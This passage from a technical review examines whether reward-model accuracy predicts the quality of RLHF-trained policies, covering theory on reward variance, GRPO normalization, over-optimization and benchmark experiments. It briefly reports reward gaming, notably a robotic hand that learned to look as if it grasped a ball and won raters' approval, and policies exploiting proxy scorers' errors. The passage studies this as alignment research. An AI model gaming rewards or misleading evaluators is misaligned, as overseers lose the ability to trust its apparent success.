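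The full version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, measured on any distribution of pairs, as long as beta is not too large for the fast reward model. At nearly every level, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so accuracy is not harmful in itself. If training continues long enough, the inaccurate model's mistakes start to matter, and Razin and colleagues note that accurate reward models are usually less prone to over-optimization. But under a KL penalty, longer training can't make up for tiny score gaps in a reward model, because even the policy that exactly solves the penalized objective stays close to the starting policy.

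The third theorem shows that the better reward model can depend on the starting policy. Suppose there are two excellent answers, and one reward model gives a score of 1 only to the first, while another gives a score of 1 only to the second. All other answers score 0. A policy that already writes the first answer 30% of the time and the second 0.0001% of the time will learn quickly from the first model, where the reward variance is 0.21, and extremely slowly from the second, where it is 0.000001. For a policy with those two probabilities swapped, the second model is better, even if both policies start with the same average true reward. A benchmark that ranks reward models without considering the policy therefore can't be right for both policies.

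Best-of-N sampling doesn't use gradients, so none of this applies to it. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, because the sample it scores highest is also the truly best one, even if the scores differ only slightly.

The guarantee requires perfect accuracy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which regret is at least about 0.17ε√N. The regret comes from an answer with a starting probability of 3/N, which has a 95% chance of appearing among the N samples. The rarer an answer is, the larger the reward model's error on it can be without raising ε, so drawing more samples exposes the policy to larger errors.

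### Normalizing the scores

Multiplying every score by ten raises the variance a hundredfold, but this may not fix slow training. Without a KL penalty, it has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten, and with a penalty it also divides the effective beta by ten. Razin and colleagues add that when the variance is low, a gradient estimated from samples may be mostly noise, which rescaling also amplifies. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the pattern of results.

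GRPO is more selective, because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores. Suppose the better of two answers has probability p and leads by Δ. Its logit then rises at these rates:

$$\text{without normalization: } p(1-p)\,\Delta \qquad\qquad \text{with normalization: } \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The normalized rate does not depend on the gap Δ. With exact gradients, normalization therefore fully corrects for scores that are too close together, but only partly corrects for a good answer that the policy rarely gives. If p is one in 10,000, the rate is 2,500 times lower than at p = 50% without normalization, and 50 times lower with it.

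Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove a similar result for questions with one correct answer and a reward of 1 or 0. In their linear policies, the gradient for a question is at most proportional to its reward variance, so after normalization it is at most proportional to the square root of the variance. They also show that low variance limits the curvature of the objective, which makes the larger steps from normalization less likely to overshoot.

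If different questions don't interfere with each other, normalization improves the convergence guarantee when the standard deviation, averaged over questions and training steps, is below 0.4 (its maximum is 0.5). In tests on maths problems, normalization helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically clear difference for one with 7 billion.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error of GRPO's sampled gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance, though sampling more answers reduces that bound. When a policy's answers are almost equally good, much of the spread in their scores may be reward model error, and GRPO's normalization enlarges that error along with the real differences.

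Other analyses find that reward variance still matters under GRPO. *MMR1* (2025) derives a minimum expected improvement per training step that is larger for prompts with higher reward variance, and shows that this relationship still holds, up to constants, after normalization. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the success probability p. With exact gradients, this function is 2 arcsin(√p), so going from 1% to 2% on one question counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51% on another. Normalization therefore changes how much weight each question gets, but the goal for each question is still to raise its success probability.

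### Errors that slow training or speed it up

High variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast training either. Shang and colleagues study which answers gain probability during policy gradient, using a single prompt, exact gradients and linear softmax policies, whose logits are linear functions of each answer's features. In the simplest case, the answers share no features and the logits follow the same formula as in a tabular policy. They distinguish five kinds of reward error:

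| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets the highest score | Harmful, because it can cause over-optimization |
| A bad answer that is more likely than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy can stall on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's starting average | Usually benign, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer the policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time |
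| A mediocre answer that is more likely than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial |

Because of the last kind, training on a faulty reward model can work better than training on the true reward. In the simulations of Shang and colleagues, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose there is one bad answer, and the policy starts with a 1% chance of giving the best answer, 50% the mediocre one and 49% the bad one. The average reward is then −0.08. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.08, or about 0.01, while the mediocre answer's logit rises at 0.5 × 0.88, or 0.44.

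The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer. As the policy's average reward approaches 0.8, the best answer's advantage over that average shrinks from 1.08 to 0.2, and the probability of the best answer falls to about 0.03% before it recovers. If the reward model instead scores the mediocre answer −1, the best answer is the only one above average from the start. The policy then takes about 1/400 as long to reach a 90% chance of giving the best answer.

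Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof covers these three reward values only if the best answer starts with a probability below about one in a million and the bad answers have a combined probability of 4% to 8%. The trap also exists outside these conditions, as the example shows.

Choosing the reward with the higher starting variance would have meant choosing the wrong one here. The starting variance is 0.81 under the true reward and only 0.04 under the faulty one, but training on the true reward is slow because the variance collapses later, when the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time.

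Rewards that give partial credit can stall training in the same way. Shang and colleagues added two constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave one point only if both were satisfied. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with half points but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. GRPO's normalization didn't prevent the stall. When the model initially satisfied the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

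With some unequal pairs of constraints, however, the model learned both quickly from half points but failed to learn them from the all-or-nothing reward. The all-or-nothing reward also has almost no variance if a policy almost never gives a fully correct answer. Sun and colleagues found in 2026 that starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing later can work better in that situation.

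### Errors among the highest-scored answers

With enough training, the policy mostly gives answers that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model's errors on those answers should matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much more they matter for the exact KL-penalized solution.

They assume that the true rewards of the starting policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also assume that the reward model's scores have the same distribution, so that the reward model only shuffles the rewards among the answers. The KL divergence of the trained policy is then the same for every such reward model. If g(u) is the true reward of an answer with score u, the trained policy's average true reward is

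$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

This is a weighted average in which the weight grows exponentially with the score. At a beta of 0.1, the top tenth of the scores has 63% of the weight, and the bottom tenth has less than 0.01%.

Suppose one reward model ranks the better half of the answers in reverse order and everything else correctly, while another reverses only the worse half. Both rank 75% of pairs correctly. Their policies have these average true rewards, compared with 0.5 before training:

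| Beta | Perfect ranking | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

With weak optimization, the two reward models are almost equally good. As beta falls, reversing the worse half has almost no effect, but reversing the better half produces over-optimization. Zhang and colleagues also find that a reward model can misrank most answers and still produce a nearly optimal policy at moderate KL divergence if it correctly ranks the top 10%.

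The assumptions exclude some common errors. Because the score depends only on the true reward, two equally good answers get the same score, which rules out a reward model that favours longer answers of the same quality. Scores must also be between 0 and 1, so no answer can get an extreme score. The basic point holds without these assumptions, since the factor e^(r/β) appears in the exact solution for any reward model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same exponential reweighting to judge reward models by their errors under the optimized policy rather than on the original data.

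An answer's weight depends on the score the reward model gives it, not on its quality, so a terrible answer with the top score has as much weight as an excellent one. Teaching a reward model to distinguish excellent answers from good ones is therefore not enough if it also overrates some bad ones.

### When a rare error matters

Shang and colleagues classify errors on rare answers as benign, but in the exact solution a single rare, overrated answer can receive most of the probability. The two results are compatible because they apply to different amounts of optimization.

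Their theorem compares training on the true reward with training on scores that are wrong only for a set of rare answers. Up to a time T, the two policies stay within a distance δ of each other if the starting probability of those answers is at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where Δ is the largest error and B is the largest length of an answer's feature vector. When B is 1, every extra unit of time divides the permitted probability by about 22,000. For any fixed starting probability, the guarantee eventually runs out.

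In simple cases, the error stays harmless for much longer than the theorem guarantees. Suppose a tabular policy has many equally good answers, and the reward model overrates one of them by a point. If that answer starts with a probability of one in 10,000, the theorem guarantees that the policies stay within one percentage point of each other only until about time 0.5, but the overrated answer remains rare until about time 10,000. The guarantee is weaker because it also covers policies in which answers share features, where raising one answer's probability can raise another's.

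Each way of using a reward model has its own threshold. For an overrated answer with starting probability p, the thresholds are roughly:

| Method | When the answer takes over | If p is 1 in 10,000 and the lead is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N reaches about 1/p | 10,000 samples |
| Exact solution under a KL penalty | The lead exceeds β log(1/p) | Beta below about 1.1 |
| Policy gradient, tabular policy without a KL penalty | Training time reaches about 1/(p × lead) | Time 1,000 |

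A policy that starts with two equally likely answers needs only 6.6 units of training time to learn to give the better one 90% of the time, if that answer scores one point higher. A run of length 100 would therefore make most of the possible improvement among common answers and stop before the rare error had much effect. Training ten times as long would ruin the policy. Early stopping can thus protect against rare errors even when the exact solution is terrible.

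A KL penalty provides little protection for some reward models, even in theory. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when scores have a heavy-tailed distribution, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. In such a distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

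Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t². A score above one million then occurs once in a trillion answers. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If the extreme scores are errors, the true reward has hardly changed.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward grows without limit as beta approaches zero, assuming the true reward itself has no upper bound. They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but outputting the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.

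Those results are reassuring about extreme scores but not about errors in general, because errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality. Bounded scores rule out the heavy-tailed failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty, which limits how much weight extreme scores can gain, also keeps the score from growing without limit for a wide class of reward distributions.

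### From simple policies to neural networks

The lower bound on training time applies to real language models, but its constant depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. This sensitivity can grow during training and weaken the bound. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward variance still closely tracked how fast the score rose, so growing sensitivity doesn't seem to make up for low variance in practice.

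Their other two theorems assume tabular policies, in which learning about one answer reveals nothing about any other. In a neural network, making one answer more likely also changes the probability of similar ones. Shang and colleagues examine this effect with linear policies. If the mediocre and best answers have opposing features, making the mediocre answer more likely makes the best one less likely, and the policy may never reach it. If their features are very similar, the policy may need a decent score for the mediocre answer to reach the best one. This might justify giving credit to a rough draft of a correct proof but not to a fluent evasion. Reward variance and starting probabilities don't distinguish the two cases.

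Because the theorems assume exact gradients, they also overstate how readily a real policy would find rare good answers. In the proofs, every answer, even a very unlikely one, contributes to each update, so a tabular policy stuck on a mediocre answer eventually moves away from it. A real training run learns only from the answers it samples. With 16 samples for a prompt, an answer with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear, and the policy may never find it. Sampling will probably also miss a rare answer that the reward model overrates, unless the same error appears across many prompts. If one answer in 10,000 contains a flattering phrase that the reward model overrates, a run with 100,000 samples will include about ten examples.

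The proofs also assume that the reward model's scores can be chosen freely. They show that a perfectly accurate model with almost no reward variance can exist, but not that fitting a Bradley–Terry loss to human preferences would produce one. That loss is lower when the model scores a clearly preferred answer well above the alternative, so training on it discourages the near-zero variance in the second theorem. This effect is weaker for answers that annotators rarely compared.

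## Experiments that vary the reward model and measure the trained policy

Researchers test how often accurate reward models train poor policies by training several reward models of different quality, optimizing a policy against each, and comparing the policies. People can't rate millions of answers, so in most of these experiments researchers replace human raters with a gold reward model and treat its scores as the truth.

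### The gold-model design

Most later experiments follow the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). In that paper, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, called the gold model, took the place of human labellers. A GPT-3 policy wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the answer it scored higher in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies learned the gold model's preferences only from its labels, as an ordinary reward model learns people's preferences only from their labels.

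Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Researchers still use this design. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, uses the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM as its gold model.

### The over-optimization curve

As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

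$$\text{best-of-}N:\;\; d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{PPO:}\;\; d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here β is a fitted number, not the weight on the KL penalty. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it predicted the gold score well for up to 60,000.

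Larger proxies had a smaller β. For PPO, α was almost the same for every proxy, so a proxy's size mainly affected how far the policy could move before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were hardly better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data more precisely. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could produce. This peak rose in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. On this curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons improves the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The pattern held when they added Bradley–Terry noise,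 which changed about a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

Better-fitted reward models usually produced better policies in these experiments. Gao and colleagues also compared proxy reward models with different combinations of model size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs gave similar gold scores in best-of-1,000 sampling, regardless of the combination.

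In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to PPO made the policy stop changing sooner, much as early stopping would, but didn't raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy's scores can't explain the fall, because it would only slow the gold score's rise.

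### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether ranking accuracy predicts policy quality. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each model. They then optimized a policy against each reward model, once with best-of-1,280 sampling and once with PPO without a KL penalty. The best-of-1,280 sampling alone required scoring about 35 million answers.

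Each of the ten reward models served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as its proxies, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. For each pair, Wen and colleagues divided the gain in gold score from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model itself. A result of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model.

The Spearman correlation between ranking accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.) The Kendall correlation was 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.47 for PPO, which means that if two combinations are picked at random, the one with the higher accuracy had the better result about 83% of the time for best-of-N and 73% for PPO.

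Accuracy was a useful guide, but proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different results. The clearest evidence comes from swapping which reward model is the proxy and which is the gold model. The swap leaves accuracy unchanged, because the two models still agree on the same share of pairs, but it often changed the results, especially under PPO. The gold score hardly fell as N increased when the gold model had been trained on unflipped labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's training labels had been flipped, even at similar accuracy.

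Wen and colleagues also calculated what to expect if the proxy's score were simply the gold score plus independent normal noise:

| Ranking accuracy | Gain in gold score per point of proxy score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

In that case accuracy would determine the result exactly. The best-of-N results included outliers that this curve doesn't explain, which again suggests that the proxies' errors weren't simple noise.

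The experiment probably makes accuracy look better than it should, because random flips are a mild kind of error. Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer to another. After 20% of the labels are flipped, 74% still favour that answer. With unlimited data, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss would still rank the two answers in the same order, but the gap between their scores would shrink from 2.2 points to 1.05. Flipping labels adds noise and narrows the gaps, but it doesn't give a reward model a consistent bias, such as a preference for flattery.

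The correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ. Shang and colleagues compared 13 public reward models and found correlations below 0.4. The estimate varies even with the same ten reward models. When Wen and colleagues tested several KL penalties, the Spearman correlation for PPO without a penalty was 0.48 instead of 0.61. It rose to 0.67 at a penalty of 0.05, perhaps because the policy stayed closer to its starting point.

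### Which test pairs predict the result

A reward model's accuracy depends on the test pairs, so Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the result best when the preferred answer came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it did so when the preferred answer came from the top and the rejected one from the middle.

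Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of optimization. PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model needs to distinguish excellent answers from average ones. Their explanation agrees with the theory for the exact solution under a KL penalty.

Replacing the original test set's answers, which came from many models, with answers from the policy's own starting model made less difference. The correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N.

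The choice of prompts also affected the correlation. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with the best-of-N results on maths, but at only 0.15 with the PPO results on maths. Best-of-N treats every prompt separately, whereas PPO trains one policy on all of them, so what the policy learns from other prompts may affect its maths answers. Replacing or rewording more of the test prompts steadily weakened the correlation for PPO.

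Wen and colleagues recommend collecting more answers per prompt. With five answers instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation between randomly drawn two-answer test sets. When the total number of answers was fixed, adding answers per prompt was generally better than adding prompts, though less so for large test sets.

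But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators who sometimes made mistakes, ranking more answers still helped best-of-N but brought no significant gain for PPO.

They also measured calibration, which is how closely the preference probabilities implied by the reward model's scores match the observed frequencies. Calibration had almost no correlation with the results of best-of-N (0.17) or PPO (0.06), so a reward model can give accurate probabilities without producing a good policy.

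### Moderately accurate reward models

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models worked best. They trained T5 language models of three sizes to answer factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by saving each reward model at many points during its training, which gave ranges of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model below the top of its accuracy range.

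Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting. They also compared the rewards given during training by the most accurate reward model with those given by the model that produced the best policy. The latter's rewards were higher and more variable for relevance, higher but less variable for factuality, and lower but more variable for completeness. Greater variability therefore can't explain all three results.

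A more serious problem is that the policies' final answers were scored by separate reward models that were only 69.6% accurate for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, about as accurate as the best of the reward models under test. In a gold-model experiment, the gold model also supplies the labels, so its scores are correct by definition. Here the labels came from elsewhere, so a policy could score well by giving answers that the scoring models mistakenly rate too highly.

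Chance may also have contributed. If ten reward models were equally good and the results varied randomly, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten. The experiment also covered only one dataset, one reward model architecture and language models that are small by current standards. It is therefore weak evidence that higher accuracy makes the policy worse.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems, allow a cleaner test because they need no scoring model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared correct rewards with noisier alternatives on reasoning tasks, and correct rewards gave the largest improvements in both model families and on every type of task. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on noisy labels gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean ones, and training on entirely wrong labels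 did no better than rewarding correct formatting alone.

Smaller amounts of noise can do little harm. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes experiments that replaced some correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong labels, test performance stayed close to that with clean labels in most settings. None of these experiments supports deliberately choosing a less accurate reward.

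### Accuracy and reward variance

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues tested the theory that policies learn slowly when the reward model gives their answers similar scores. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold model and Pythia-2.8B as the starting policy. They trained five reward models on answer pairs labelled by ArmoRM. Each was trained on a different mix of pairs from the starting policy and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models.

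They built a sixth reward model by taking ArmoRM's own scores and squeezing them closer together without changing their order. This model ranks every pair correctly but has low reward variance. They put all the models on a common scale before comparing them:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
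| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs, or passes through the prompts, and repeated each run three times. The reward model whose scores were squeezed into a narrow range improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models improved the policy more than the gold model did.

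After one epoch, the improvement in gold score had these correlations with the properties of the six reward models:

| Property | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Reward variance and both accuracies combined | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The −0.28 doesn't mean that accuracy on the policy's answers is harmful, because with only six reward models, the artificial one strongly influences the result. The Spearman correlation for the same data is positive, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on the choice of reward models.

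The results for the five ordinary reward models also don't show whether higher reward variance or higher accuracy on the policy's answers made some of them better, because both rose with the share of training pairs that came from the policy. The reward model with squeezed scores shows that even perfect accuracy isn't enough when the scores are too close together.

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy of the five on that dataset and the lowest on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern improved policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimization. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the source of the test answers mattered less, probably because all ten reward models had learned from the same answers, so a model that was accurate on one kind of answer was likely to be accurate on others.

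The advantage of a high-variance reward model didn't last. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the trained reward models than under the gold model, and over-optimization could make it fall. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold score at a smaller KL divergence. The best choice of reward model therefore depends partly on when developers plan to stop training the policy.

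Which reward model works best also depends on the starting policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. For every policy, training with the reward model that had the highest reward variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the gold score didn't rise as much.

### Reward models that write their verdicts

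A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that reads two answers and writes which one is better, whereas the reward models discussed so far give each answer a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares answer-only judges of creative writing, which write just the verdict, with thinking judges, which reason in writing first.

The gold model was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled more pairs for training smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Thinking judges predicted the gold labels more accurately than answer-only judges at every size.

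Raychev and colleagues then trained policies with online DPO, in which the judge chose between two stories that the policy wrote for each prompt. They used the gold model to compare stories from different stages of training and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

The answer-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak rating in every setting except the one with the smallest policy. Averaged over all eight settings, the gap was 126 Elo points, which means the gold model would choose the better policy's story about 67% of the time.

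A similar reversal appeared during the training of a single thinking judge. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the final one.

Larger differences in accuracy had a clearer effect. With the untrained 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, which was about 60% accurate, the policy peaked at 542 Elo. With the trained version of that judge, the policy peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, even as the judge's rating of it continued to rise. Policies trained with thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for answer-only judges, so over-optimization may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of judge.

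*R-Align* (2026) also reports a weak correlation (0.37) between generative reward models' accuracy on one benchmark and the performance of the policies trained with them. However, those accuracies were all between about 73% and 76%, which leaves little room for a strong correlation, since differences that small may not predict which policy will be better.

Raychev and colleagues trained answer-only judges by supervised learning and thinking judges by GRPO, so the result may come from the training method instead of the written reasoning. The gold model was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and may have shared preferences with the answer-only judges. They ran each setting only once and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the gold model's comparisons, which leaves out variation between training runs. By that estimate, the advantage was clearly above zero in only five of the eight settings.

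They also had a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 pairs (52.5%), which is too close to half to show which policy is better. It chose that policy's story in 17 of 40 pairs (42.5%) in one setting and 25 of 40 (62.5%) in the other, while the gold ratings imply win rates of about 68% and 82%. The answer-only policy's advantage may therefore be largely specific to the gold model.

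Another reason for caution is that the gold model compares two stories at a time, so it cannot penalize a policy for reusing the same opening across stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model gives experimenters a true reward that they know exactly, so they can see when the gold score starts to fall or build a reward model that makes no ranking errors. Razin and colleagues found that such a reward model can still train a policy slowly, and this finding doesn't depend on whether the preferences of ArmoRM, their gold model, resemble people's. Correlations from these experiments are harder to generalize, because they depend on which reward models the experimenters trained and what kinds of errors those models made.

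Gao and colleagues point out that over-optimization in practice can arise because the reward model doesn't match the labels or because the labels don't match what people want. Their experiment measures only the first problem. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as though it was grasping a ball when it wasn't, and people approved. A gold model trained on such judgements would score that behaviour as a success.

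A gold model may also share errors with its proxies, especially if they come from the same model family, and experiments that use it will then understate over-optimization. For example, if both overrate answers that sound confident, training would raise both scores, and the experiment would record an improvement that people wouldn't notice. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real feedback.

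Finally, a gold model can be much easier to imitate than people are. All of Wen and colleagues' reward models had the same architecture, so a proxy could in principle have reproduced the gold model exactly. In operations research, training for accuracy works best in this situation. Human preferences may not fit any reward model exactly, and people often disagree with one another, whereas a gold model gives a particular answer the same score every time.

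## Do benchmark scores predict which reward model trains the better policy?

Most developers choose among existing reward models, which differ in size, architecture and training data. These models' errors probably vary more than those in a gold-model experiment, where the reward models usually share an architecture. Benchmarks are meant to help developers choose. Each is a fixed set of prompts and answers, and a reward model's score is usually its ranking accuracy on that set.

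Several groups have tested whether benchmark scores predict policy quality by training a policy with each of many reward models. The correlations they report between a reward model's score and its policy's quality range from below zero to about 0.9.

### Selecting answers and training on them

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on it and then used each one to pick the best of 16 answers to each question in seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences. The Pearson correlation between the benchmark scores and the best-of-16 results was 0.87.

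The researchers chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got more of their 16 answers right. With stronger models, the choice of answer mattered less, so the results were a weaker test of the reward models. The correlation may therefore be lower for a strong policy.

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 reward models, and averaged each policy's scores on nine tests. Before training, the average was 54.1. (The best-of-16 averages below come from a different set of tests, so they aren't comparable with the PPO averages.)

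| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Different model family | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Same family, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

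Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score made no visible difference to how well the PPO policy performed. The policy averaged 60.2 when trained with the reward model that scored 49.8, and 59.8 with the one that scored 68.5. DPO on the same kind of preference data reached 60.3, so something other than the reward model, such as the data or the size of the policy, may have limited performance.

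### Reward models from another family

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores trained some of the worst policies. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. One of them scored 72.6 on the benchmark, and its policy averaged 54.5, barely better than before training. A reward model trained on flipped labels, which scored below chance on the benchmark, produced a policy that averaged almost the same, 54.2.

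These three reward models had the best results of all 17 in best-of-16 sampling with the same language model, so they could judge its answers well. The problem therefore arose during training. The scale of their scores may be the cause, since the same KL penalty restrains a policy more when the scores are closer together. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05), and the gap remained. PPO may also have moved the policy towards answers that these reward models misjudged. Best-of-16 sampling would be less likely to reveal this because it only selects from the starting policy's answers.

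Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on. They compared how different reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. The preference remained when they separated the reward models by training data. This shows that the underlying language model affects a reward model's scores, but it doesn't explain the failure in PPO.

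The evidence for the family effect is narrow because it comes from three reward models, all built on one language model that is closely related to the policy. Both models, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, started from the same pretrained Llama model. The experiment couldn't include more distant families because all 17 reward models had to use the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

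The two reward models with mismatched prompts were trained only on Skywork, a public preference dataset, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu dataset. Their policies improved less than those of the three Tulu-based reward models trained on both datasets. Unlike the Llama-based reward models, the two Skywork-only models also did relatively badly in best-of-16, so they may simply have been worse at scoring this policy's answers.

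### Policies judged by voters

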